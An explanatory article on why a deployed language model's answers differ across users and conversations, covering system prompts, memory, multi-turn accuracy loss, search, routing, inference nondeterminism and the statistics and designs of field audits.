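# How a deployed AI model's behaviour varies across users and conversations, and why it is hard to audit

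## What does it mean for one model to behave differently for different users?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, then deploys it in an assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, where the same network answers every user. Users do not all get the same answers, because the network computes each reply from all the text it receives, and the user's question is often only a small part of that text.

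Suppose two people ask the same assistant, "How should I ask my boss for a raise?" on the same afternoon. One is a consultant who has used the assistant for a year. Before her question, the model receives a page of instructions from the developer, a few stored notes (she is vice-president of strategy at her firm and likes short answers) and twenty earlier messages about her annual review. The other person opened a free account that morning. Before his question, the model receives only the developer's instructions and a greeting in which he gave his name. The model therefore receives two very different inputs that end with the same question.

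The *model* is the trained network that produces text. The *deployed system* is the model together with the instructions, memory, tools, filters and routing through which people use it. Routing sends each request to a particular version of a model. *Context* is everything the model receives besides the user's current question. It usually begins with a *system prompt*, which is a set of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the conversation. Users normally don't see the system prompt. The context may also include *memory*, which is information the system keeps from a user's earlier conversations.

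Most people use a deployed system through its *chat interface*, the consumer app or website. Software and most researchers query the model through an *API*, a programming interface. By default, an API request doesn't include the product's system prompt or any user's memory. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between "models" and "systems", and call what lies between the user's input, the model and the final response "middle layers".

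A deployed model is used in a very large number of contexts. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). It had 100 million in November 2023, according to the list of OpenAI's disclosures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Wang, Baumann and colleagues cite press figures that ChatGPT's users send billions of prompts a day. At that volume, a fault that affects one answer in a million occurs thousands of times a day.

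The consultant and the newcomer are invented, but the effect is real. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste set questions into their own accounts, and also sent the same questions to the same models through the API. When the question asked for companies to recommend, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers and 35% of the answers from users' accounts. Some of that gap may come from instructions that a chat product adds for every user, which can change an answer on their own. Chance also contributes. Measuring how much of the variation depends on who is asking requires separating these sources.

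### Chance and context

Models usually pick each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same question in the same context can produce different answers, which is called *run-to-run variation*. *Between-context variation* is the difference between the answers that different contexts produce on average, over enough runs for chance to even out.

A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits the two. Let Y be the score of an answer, say 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not, and let C be the context. Then

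Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|C)] + Var(E[Y|C])

The first term on the right is the run-to-run part, which is the variance of scores within one context, averaged over all contexts. The other term is the between-context part, which is the variance of the contexts' average scores. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026), a paper on training methods, gives the same identity and calls the two parts intra-context and inter-context. The identity holds because the difference between a score and the overall average is the sum of two differences, one between the score and its context's average and one between that average and the overall average. Squaring the sum also produces a cross term, but this averages to zero because the differences between scores and their context's average cancel out within each context.

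Now take a deployed system whose users fall into two equal groups, with contexts of two different kinds.

| | Group A | Group B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 99% | 91% | 95% |
| Failures per 100 answers | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Variance within the group | 0.0099 | 0.0819 | 0.0459 (average) |

The total variance of a yes-or-no score with an average of 0.95 is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Each group's average lies 0.04 from the overall average, so the between-context part is 0.04 squared, or 0.0016, and the run-to-run part is the remaining 0.0459. The difference between the groups therefore makes up only about 3% of the variance, even though people in Group B encounter failures nine times as often as people in Group A.

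The share is so small because each answer is scored only as acceptable or not, which makes individual scores noisy even when the probability of an acceptable answer is fixed. The share shrinks further as failures get rarer. If the groups got acceptable answers 99.9% and 99.1% of the time, Group B would again fail nine times as often, but the between-context part would drop to 0.3% of the total variance. A low share of variance is therefore not evidence that users get equal treatment, especially when failures are rare and serious.

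An auditor might test this system with the bare question, without history or memory. If the system responds as it does in Group A's contexts, it scores 99%. Repeating the question ten thousand times makes that estimate more precise but gives no information about Group B. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the general rule for its own estimator. With N prompts and M answers to each, the variance of the estimate is the between-prompt part divided by N, plus the within-prompt part divided by N times M, so raising M shrinks only the within-prompt part. In this example, the estimated average has a typical error of about 4 percentage points when a thousand answers come from one randomly chosen context, compared with 0.7 points when they come from a thousand different contexts.

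If the answers are spread so widely that each user has only one, differences between users cannot be separated from chance. Every user then scores either 0 or 1, all the chance variation looks like a difference between users, and the apparent between-user variance in the example is 0.0475, about thirty times the true value. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that a simple split becomes reasonably stable once most combinations of task and prompt have 20 to 30 answers. Even that seems too few for rare failures, since twenty answers per user would still give an apparent between-user variance of 0.0039 in the example, more than twice the true value. For sparse data, the paper uses a statistical model that moves each noisy average towards the common average, with the strongest adjustment where there are fewest answers.

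Estimates of how much variation comes from the prompt and how much from chance differ a good deal, partly because researchers score different things. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to chance within one model. For quantity of output, the figures are 4% and 34%. Most of the remainder in both cases comes from the choice of model. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 benchmark questions with typos, stray spaces or paraphrases that left the correct answer unchanged. These edits accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a given model was right. The researchers ran each version only once, so that figure includes some chance variation, and they treat it as an upper bound.

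### Which differences need a reason

The formula does not distinguish good differences from bad ones. If Y is the reading level of an answer, a large between-context part is desirable, because a twelve-year-old and a pharmacist need different explanations. Users also want an assistant to vary its language and its choice of relevant facts. Someone who pays tax in Chile, for example, needs Chilean rules. But differences in accuracy, refusals or political slant need a justification, partly because the users they disadvantage rarely find out. Each user sees only their own answer and cannot tell whether somebody else got a better one.

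The same difference between answers can be legitimate or unfair, because a cue about the user often carries more than one kind of information. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) describe a user who mentions being "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm". The title signals high status, but it is also relevant to many requests. Suppose the consultant gets assertive negotiating tactics and a newcomer gets hedged suggestions. If her answer draws on how pay works at senior level in consulting, it is good advice. If the model merely writes more boldly for people who sound important, the newcomer has missed out on advice he could have used. Both explanations can produce the same pair of answers. Abeliuk and colleagues warn that forcing the answers to be equal could erase legitimate sensitivity to context, which current correction methods cannot distinguish from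 bias.

Refusals raise the same difficulty. It is defensible for a model to tell a nurse the toxic dose of a painkiller but refuse to tell someone who wrote about suicide an hour earlier, whereas it is not defensible for it to refuse because of the user's dialect.

Much fairness research started from a simpler rule, that any difference between groups is a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and found that 32 are based on treating groups identically. They give cases where that rule produces errors. The US military draft applies only to men. A synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. A shop that bans headwear at work may refuse a baseball cap but must accommodate a hijab.

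They then wrote 16,000 questions, only half of which call for a distinction between groups, and tried them on ten models in late 2024. Instructions to avoid bias made some models deny facts they had previously stated correctly, such as that women are over-represented in a particular occupation. The opposite instructions helped the models recognise real differences, but also led them to draw distinctions where none belonged. Wang, Phan and colleagues doubt that any single prompt will get a model to differentiate in the right cases.

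The questions concern groups they name rather than the person asking, so the result applies to users only by analogy. Those models are also old now, but the weakness seems to have lasted. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) cites work from this year in which current models still do poorly on such tasks, though its title questions the usual explanation that they lack the ability.

Wang, Phan and colleagues also separate descriptive questions from normative ones. Who is subject to the draft is a descriptive question that law or fact settles, while whether a costume party guest should avoid wearing a war bonnet is a normative question whose answer depends on a value that somebody has to state first. The distinction is useful in an audit because anyone who reports that a model's political slant shifts from user to user likewise has to say what an even-handed answer would have been.

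The score has to account for all of this. If Y means "acceptable for this user", a simpler explanation for a child is not penalised and a wrong one counts as a failure, but the scorer must then know something about the user. With thousands of answers to score, auditors mostly use a *grader*, a language model instructed to label or score another model's answers. Graders do well on narrow tasks such as scoring test questions, where Wang, Baumann and colleagues checked 1,280 automatically scored items by hand and agreed with the scoring on 98.7%. Graders find broad judgements harder. When Abeliuk and colleagues had one rate helpfulness from 1 to 5, its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the average human rating (1 would mean identical rankings).

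Random grading errors make a model's behaviour appear to vary more from run to run. Errors that depend on the user are worse, because a grader that reacts to a name or job title can create an apparent difference between users that did not come from the tested model. Abeliuk and colleagues gave their graders anonymised answers but still list this problem among their study's limitations.

### Audit designs

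An *audit* is a planned examination of how a deployed system behaves, usually by people who can see its answers but not its workings. In a *field audit*, real users ask predetermined questions through their own accounts and share the replies with the auditor. If recruiting people costs too much, an auditor can use a *sock puppet*, a simulated user with an invented profile, history or account. A *paired-prompt audit* keeps the request fixed and changes only a cue about the user, such as a name, so any difference in the average answers must come from the cue. *Log analysis* uses production traffic, the real conversations a deployed system handles, to estimate a behaviour's prevalence, which is the share of conversations or answers that show it. *Replay* has a different model answer past conversations from the same point, so the context stays the same while the model changes.

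## Which parts of a request change the answer?

The system prompt, the consultant's stored notes and the earlier messages all affect the reply to her question about a raise. So do web search, the choice of model and the partly random choice of words. She and any outside auditor see only some of these factors.

| Layer | What it adds | What the user sees | What an outside auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
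| System prompt | Instructions from the developer and the business | Usually nothing | Write a new one through the API, but not read the product's own |
| Memory | Notes and a summary of past chats | The notes, but not the summary | Study accounts that users donate |
| Conversation so far | Earlier messages and replies | Everything | Set it exactly |
| Search, tools, location | Documents, tool results, country, local time | Some results and links | Repeat the question from different places |
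| Routing and experiments | The choice of model and settings | Sometimes a model name | Request a named model through the API |
| Sampling and rounding | Chance | Nothing | Often set the randomness, but not the server's load |

### System prompts

A bank's help desk, a recipe app and a tutoring site may all send their customers' questions to the same model, each with its own system prompt. The model's developer writes a base layer of instructions, and each business adds more. Both layers are meant to take priority over what the user types. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that each party normally sees only the instructions it wrote, so a business that notices biased answers can't tell whether its own prompt caused them. Asking the model to reveal its instructions isn't a reliable way to find out. For example, a system prompt that Microsoft's Azure service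 suggests to businesses tells the model to decline such requests because its rules are confidential.

Neumann and colleagues tested whether a fact about a user has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's own message. They used six commercial models from 2024 and 50 descriptions of people, covering topics such as religion, politics, health and sexuality. In one version, the system prompt told the model that it was talking to, say, a Christian. In the other, the user's message began "I am a Christian." The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a sentiment classifier scored how negative each text was from 0 to 1. For each group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score from the highest across all the supposed readers. A large difference means that the description depended heavily on who the model was told it was writing for.

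In five of the six models, this difference was larger when the fact was in the system prompt than in the user's message, by between 0.06 and 0.34. GPT-4o mini showed practically no effect of placement. The effect was largest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which described political centrists as people who protect an unjust status quo when the system prompt named a socialist reader, and as cowardly when it named a nationalist one. When the readers introduced themselves in their own messages, both got nearly the same neutral paragraph.

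The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of placement as cleanly as its title suggests. The system prompt also included an instruction, missing from the other version, to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". Some of the effect, perhaps most of it, may come from that instruction. But a business could easily write something similar with good intentions, and its customers would have no way of knowing.

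The placement of information about a user's identity also affected the models' decisions. In each of 40 scenarios, the models ranked four cases by priority, such as patients waiting for an organ, and the researchers compared the rankings with ones made without any information about the user. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, an explicit identity changed the rankings more when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. When the prompt only hinted at the identity through tastes and habits, the user's message had the greater effect in the larger models. An auditor therefore can't test only one placement and assume it has the larger effect.

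### Memory

ChatGPT keeps two kinds of information from earlier conversations. The older kind is *saved memories*, which are short notes such as "User prefers concise answers." The model writes them during a chat by calling a tool named "bio", either when the user asks it to remember something or when the information seems useful for later. The system can then add the notes to the context of new conversations.

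Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied these notes in chat histories donated by 80 people, who had obtained them from OpenAI under European data protection law. They found 2,050 notes across 1,058 conversations by locating each call to the bio tool and tracing it to the message that triggered it. Only 84 notes (4%) followed a message with wording such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without a detected request. A search for trigger words misses requests worded differently, so the true share of unrequested notes could be somewhat lower.

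Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports a similar result from a larger collection. Of 12,112 notes from 766 users, only 0.6% showed signs of an explicit request. GPT-5 labelled the notes, and Garimella calls the analysis a first pass.

How much ChatGPT remembers varies a lot from person to person. Garimella began with more than 1,200 donated histories. Over a third of the donors had no notes, while the rest had about 16 each on average. Dash and colleagues' 80 donors were all regular users with at least 100 conversations. Of these, 65 had notes, and they averaged about 32 each.

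About 65% of the notes in Garimella's set contain nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Names appear in 15% and family details in 4%. Some notes are far more revealing, including lists of psychiatric drugs with their doses, a database password from a student's homework and a record of late mortgage payments. Another 6% identify somebody other than the user, such as a child, a colleague or a former partner, who can't know that the note exists.

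Dash and colleagues classified 28% of the notes they studied as containing personal data, and 7% as containing data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, above all health. They also found psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure, in 52%. GPT-4o assigned the legal labels and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The notes seem mostly accurate, since 84% were based directly on what the user had written.

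OpenAI's published rules for what ChatGPT may store seem to have loosened. The documentation that Dash and colleagues cite bars ChatGPT from storing sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asks it to. In the newer help page that Garimella describes, OpenAI instead warns users that sensitive information may appear in memory if they share it, and refers them to the memory controls or a temporary chat.

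The other kind of memory is harder to inspect. In April 2025 OpenAI began to let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats, at first for paying customers and from June for free users. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reports that the system keeps a detailed summary of earlier conversations, updates it often and inserts it whenever a new chat starts. He got ChatGPT to print his summary, which described his programming interests, his town, his fondness for pelicans and the tone he liked in replies. It also recorded that 25% of his recent messages had been "good interaction quality" and 7% bad.

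A model generates this kind of printout, so it may contain errors. But Willison's included his account's age in weeks and the exact version of his phone's software, which a model is unlikely to have guessed, and it is consistent with the findings of an investigation by Johann Rehberger that he cites.

Willison noticed the feature when he uploaded a photo of his dog and asked for a pelican costume. The picture came back with a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives, which he had not mentioned in that chat. The summary also spoiled his test of whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because the model already had his location.

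Users can delete saved notes one at a time, but according to Willison, they could keep a conversation out of the summary only by archiving it or turning the feature off. In August 2025 OpenAI added a setting that confines memory to a single project. An auditor who tests from a personal account has the same problem Willison had, and one who tests from an empty account leaves out the memory that most regular users have. The next section covers field audits, which measure how much memory and the rest of an account change real answers.

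### The conversation so far

Each time it replies, a model rereads the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers. People rarely state everything they need in one message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how spreading a request over several messages affects accuracy.

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" split 600 test instructions from six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, into pieces. One of the originals is a school problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. A small model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

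Laban and colleagues gave 15 models every task in three forms: the original instruction in one message, the instruction split into pieces and listed in one message, and the same pieces spread over several turns. The list is a control because it has the same reworded text as the multi-turn version but puts it all in one message. They ran each combination of model, task and form ten times, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

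Models scored on average 39% lower when the instruction was spread over several turns than when they received the original in full. They scored only about 5% lower when given the reworded instruction as a list, so rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93% of the time from the full instruction, 87% from the list and 46% over several turns. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the instruction into just two messages was enough to lower scores.

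Results also varied more over several turns, which the average doesn't show. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its ten scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). Good runs got 16% worse over several turns, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did in a given run depended far more on chance.

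The transcripts suggest that the loss occurred because the models tended to offer a full solution before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then kept relying on their early attempts when the missing facts arrived. Repeating all the earlier information in each new message recovered only 15–20% of the loss.

Laban and colleagues think that real conversations probably go worse, since their simulated user always supplied everything needed and stayed on topic. The model also had several chances to answer, and each conversation ended as soon as it gave a correct one. But real users don't usually give one fact at a time, and they can object to a bad answer, which the simulated user didn't do. The 39% is best read as the models' loss under one kind of strain, rather than the loss an ordinary user suffers.

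Newer models have the same weakness to a smaller degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python programming.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), an independent replication from September 2026, found a milder effect on a different task. It split 750 trivia questions that require several facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director, and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. When the models could look up documents, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average. The good runs barely changed, but the gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%, so the loss again came mainly from unreliability. The average quality of answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B hardly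 fell, but its runs became nearly twice as variable.

Handa and Azad's results also qualify the claim that rewording hardly matters. When their models answered from what they had learned in training, without documents, the score fell by 4 points out of 100, and 2.5 of those points came from presenting the pieces as a list. The baseline also matters in speech. In *SCB* (2026), a test of spoken conversations, every commercial system did worse when given the pieces over several turns than when given them in one turn. But GPT-4o Realtime did better over several turns (76.6%) than on the original question (70%).

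Researchers disagree about why this happens. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the tasks but misjudge what the user wants when a request is incomplete. *Found in Conversation* (2026) fits that view, because extra training on divided problems recovered 75–100% of the lost accuracy. Such a quick recovery would be surprising if the models lacked the ability. However, the tests in that paper used fairly small models and narrow tasks.

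Evidence from real people's questions is more limited. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested several models on patients' real medical questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the opening question to 59 by the third. But each follow-up is a different question and may be harder. Attributing the drop to the conversation requires a design that keeps the task fixed, like Laban and colleagues'.

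Unlike memory and system prompts, this layer is entirely visible to an auditor. Anyone can write a ten-message history, send it through the API and compare the answer with the answer to the same question in a new conversation. Most tests still use single, complete questions, which models answer most accurately and consistently.

### Search, tools and location

If the consultant asks what people in her position earn, the system may search the web and add what it finds to the model's context. The model then answers from those documents as well as from its training. The wording of her question, or of a search query based on it, affects which documents the search returns, so two people who want the same fact can get answers based on different evidence.

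Handa and Azad tested how sensitive search is to the wording of a request. They measured the share of passages needed to answer a question that appeared in the top five results, first using the original question and then using the same information written as a list of conversational remarks. Averaged over six search methods, the share fell from 57% to 49%. It fell from 46% to 19% for a traditional method that matches the words of the query, because the conversational wording hid the useful terms. Another method, which first uses a language model to pick out the names in the query, found slightly more with the conversational wording. These searches ran on a small, fixed collection of texts, and results from a live web search that changes by the hour could vary more.

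When Handa and Azad compared only cases in which both versions had retrieved every passage needed, the conversational version still scored 11.6 points lower.

The system also adds facts about the user's situation. Willison's printout listed his country (with a warning that this might be wrong if he was disguising his connection), his device, the local hour and his subscription plan. Questions about restaurants or tax need a location to be answered well, but the system includes these facts with every other question too. An auditor in Dublin who wants to know what users in Lagos receive has to test from Lagos, or at least imitate the connection, and can't be sure which other signals the system has picked up.

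### Routing and product experiments

One product name can cover several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers, and it moved users to smaller versions once they reached their usage limits. Two people who asked "GPT-5" the same question might therefore get answers from different models, depending on how hard the question looked and how much they had already used the service that day.

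Willison's printout from earlier that year shows signs of this mixture, with his past conversations divided among five models. Two of the labels, including "i-mini-m", look like internal codes rather than names a customer would recognise. He could choose models himself at the time, so the list doesn't show how many of the switches were automatic.

Companies also run product experiments, in which they randomly assign groups of users to different versions. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o this way on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. Random assignment lets the company attribute any difference between the groups to the change it made. An outsider who doesn't know which users are in which group sees only that some users get different answers, and may attribute the difference to something about those users.

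An audit can also miss a small experiment. If a company gives a new version to 2% of its users, an auditor who recruits 50 people at random has a 36% chance of including nobody from that group. Even if the auditor does include someone, they still have to recognise the odd answer as a sign of a different version. Auditors can avoid this problem by specifying a model through the API, but then they can't learn which models the chat product uses.

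### Random choice and rounding

The last layer is the weighted random draw that picks each next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the system uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, which should make the answer to a given input the same every time.

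In practice, the same request doesn't always get the same answer, and the reason involves the other people using the service at that moment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, explains how this happens.

Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again after rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A language model performs a huge number of such additions for every token, with rounding errors much smaller than the ones in this example.

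The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can work through a whole sum by itself. With a small one, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may divide a long sum among several cores and then add up the partial results. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, which makes the total very slightly different. The number of other people's requests can therefore affect the consultant's answer, although their content doesn't leak into it.

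A tiny error in the token probabilities usually doesn't change the answer, because the most probable token stays ahead. But if two tokens are almost tied, the error can reverse their order. The model then writes a different word, and the rest of the answer can change too, because the model computes every later token from the text so far.

A server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of simultaneous requests, but that set changes from one moment to the next, and no individual user can observe or control it. Engineers had commonly attributed the variation in answers to parallel processing itself, on the theory that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. When Thinking Machines Lab tested this by multiplying the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

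To see how often the words change, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Both are true. The company didn't score the answers for quality, so the test doesn't show that some users get worse information.

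The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers were identical. The software runs more slowly, however, because the chip can no longer use the fastest method for each load. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with a first version of the remedy and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the group built the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Providers can therefore offer repeatable answers if they accept slower responses, but an auditor who queries a commercial service can't count on getting them. If an answer changes at temperature 0, that alone isn't evidence that the provider has changed the model.

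Small differences matter more in a conversation than in a single reply. Laban and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with GPT-4o at temperature 0. When the model received the full instruction at once, the gap between its good and bad runs shrank from 18 points to 3. When the instruction came in pieces, the gap was still about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Every reply becomes part of the context for the next, so one different word in the first turn can lead the model to a different assumption in the second and a different answer at the end.

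## How different are the answers that real people get?

People who ask ChatGPT or Gemini for recommendations in their own accounts get far more varied answers than researchers get through the API. ChatGPT's memory explains some differences between users, including a small shift in political slant. Three research groups have measured such differences with real users or their conversations, and each held different factors constant.

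### The same 13 questions in 800 accounts

The study that found the gap in Tesla recommendations had the most users. In spring 2025, Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants opened a new chat for each of 13 questions. The API comparison used the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

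Nine of the questions asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, haircuts, credit cards and places to live in California. The researchers measured variety by how many different items appeared, how often answers included the five most popular items, and how evenly the choices were spread. Users' answers varied more than API answers by all three measures on all nine questions. Patagonia appeared in 91% of API answers but 37% of users' answers, a drop similar to Tesla's.

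Wang, Ho and Koyejo also tried to imitate personal accounts with three kinds of sock puppet. The first placed a random conversation from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, before the question. The second used the WildChat conversation most relevant to the question. The third gave the model an invented user profile, such as a mayor who wants better public health services in the village. Only the invented profiles produced recommendations as varied as those real accounts received, and often they produced more variety. Even so, the recommendations themselves could be quite different from the ones real users received.

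The other four questions came from benchmarks. Two were college medicine questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, and two were short moral judgements from the ETHICS set. On one of the medicine questions, users between them received all four possible answers, only one of which is correct. The researchers chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently through the API, because questions with obvious answers would have revealed no differences. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often people get wrong answers to ordinary questions.

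For a broader estimate, they gave 514 MMLU questions to ten simulated users of each model. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated plain runs, and every simulated Gemini user scored below every plain run. The spread was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini's answers after strangers' conversations included at least one that hadn't appeared in ten plain API answers. Another ten plain answers would also include some new ones by chance, so the conversations didn't cause all of that 23%.

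### Why the gap isn't all personalisation

Besides memory, a chat product has its own system prompt, search tools, settings and routing, and any of these could make recommendations more varied for everybody. Each participant also asked each question only once, so someone whose answer didn't include Tesla might have seen it by asking again.

Answers can differ widely even when the model has no personal information about the user. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test in which the research studio Convovo ordered models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections. Through the API, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers. The consumer version of ChatGPT initially declined to choose when Convovo asked it the same question.

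*Personalization in Practice*, a companion paper on the 800 users by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, reports that only 238 of the 400 ChatGPT users had any notes saved in memory. If the Tesla figures hold for ChatGPT, and users without notes got Tesla as often as the API did, Tesla would have appeared in about 38% of all users' answers even if nobody with notes had received it. The observed figure was 35%, so saved notes alone are very unlikely to explain the difference between users' answers and the API's.

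The dating-app question provides similar evidence. Through the API, Gemini named an app for queer users in 39% of its answers, but only 8 of the 72 queer participants who asked in the Gemini app received such a recommendation. Tailoring should have made these recommendations more common for queer participants, so the Gemini app itself probably made them rarer. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern. It named no such app through the API but recommended one to 14 of its 77 queer participants. This increase is weak evidence of tailoring, because only two of the 60 people to whom ChatGPT recommended Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, were queer men.

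Wang, Beeghly and colleagues measure personalisation by the share of recommendations outside the five most common ones. This measure also counts random variety, as the Grindr result shows. Other results do depend on the person. Users reported that 59% of ChatGPT's restaurant answers and 81% of Gemini's were local, excluding answers that named only chain restaurants. Both products suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods. Most of the other planned tests for differences by race, gender or sexual orientation found no statistically clear difference. Invented user profiles produced much larger differences, so tests with constructed identities may exaggerate the differences real users experience.

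Some answers barely varied. Asked for five cuisines to cook for dinner, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican to 378 of 387 users.

One weakness of the sample is that only half of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it. Some dropped out because they didn't want to log in to a chatbot account. Wang, Ho and Koyejo also checked some of the conversations through shared links, and 4 of the 32 usable ones contained earlier messages, although the instructions called for a new chat each time.

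### Memory on and memory off

Switching memory on and off within one account rules out most of these other explanations. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) did this with 160 ChatGPT users between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterms. The users lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races.

A browser extension sent each question through the participant's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about candidates' positions or the effect of tariffs. Others were requests for voting advice, such as which Texas Senate candidate would suit someone worried mainly about living costs. There were also requests for local news, such as what had happened at a rally. Participants could hide any part of an answer before sharing it.

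Two graders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers together in random order and weren't told which had used memory. A grader that leans slightly towards one party therefore affects the scores with and without memory alike, so most of its bias cancels out in the comparison.

Answers vary from run to run, so one answer with memory would usually differ from one without it even if memory did nothing. The repeated answers show how large that ordinary difference is. Suppose the two answers with memory score 1 and 2, and the two without it score −1 and 0. The four pairs that mix the settings differ by 2, 1, 3 and 2 points, an average of 2. The two pairs within a setting each differ by 1 point. Subtracting 1 from 2 leaves an excess of 1 point over the run-to-run variation.

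For a single question, that excess could be chance. But if memory had no effect, all four answers would come from the same distribution, and the excess would average zero over many users and questions. The account, the user's name and the product's standing instructions are the same in both settings, so they can't cause the excess.

CITP found an average excess of 0.12 standard deviations. One standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of scores, was about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. If memory made no difference, the probability of a result at least this large (the p-value) would be below 0.001. The excess was 20% of the ordinary difference between two answers, which must therefore have been about 0.6 standard deviations, so chance changed the slant of an answer much more than memory did.

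However, memory probably changes a single answer by more than 0.12. When scores already vary by chance, shifting one set of answers brings some pairs closer together and pushes others apart, so the average distance grows slowly. If the scores follow a bell curve, raising that distance from 0.6 to 0.72 requires a typical shift of about half a standard deviation, in either political direction.

Alternatively, memory might make answers more erratic without changing their average. How plausible this is depends on the baseline for the mixed pairs, which CITP describes in two ways. In the summary, the baseline is two answers that both lack memory, but in the main text it is two answers in the same setting. With the summary's baseline, memory would only have to increase the scatter by 37% to produce the whole effect. With the main text's baseline, it would have to increase the scatter about fivefold,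 which is hard to believe.

With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party (p < 0.05). The shift was 0.11 for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, although the Republican shift isn't statistically significant by itself. The answer with memory scored at least a point closer to the user's party in 19% of comparisons and at least a point further away in 14%.

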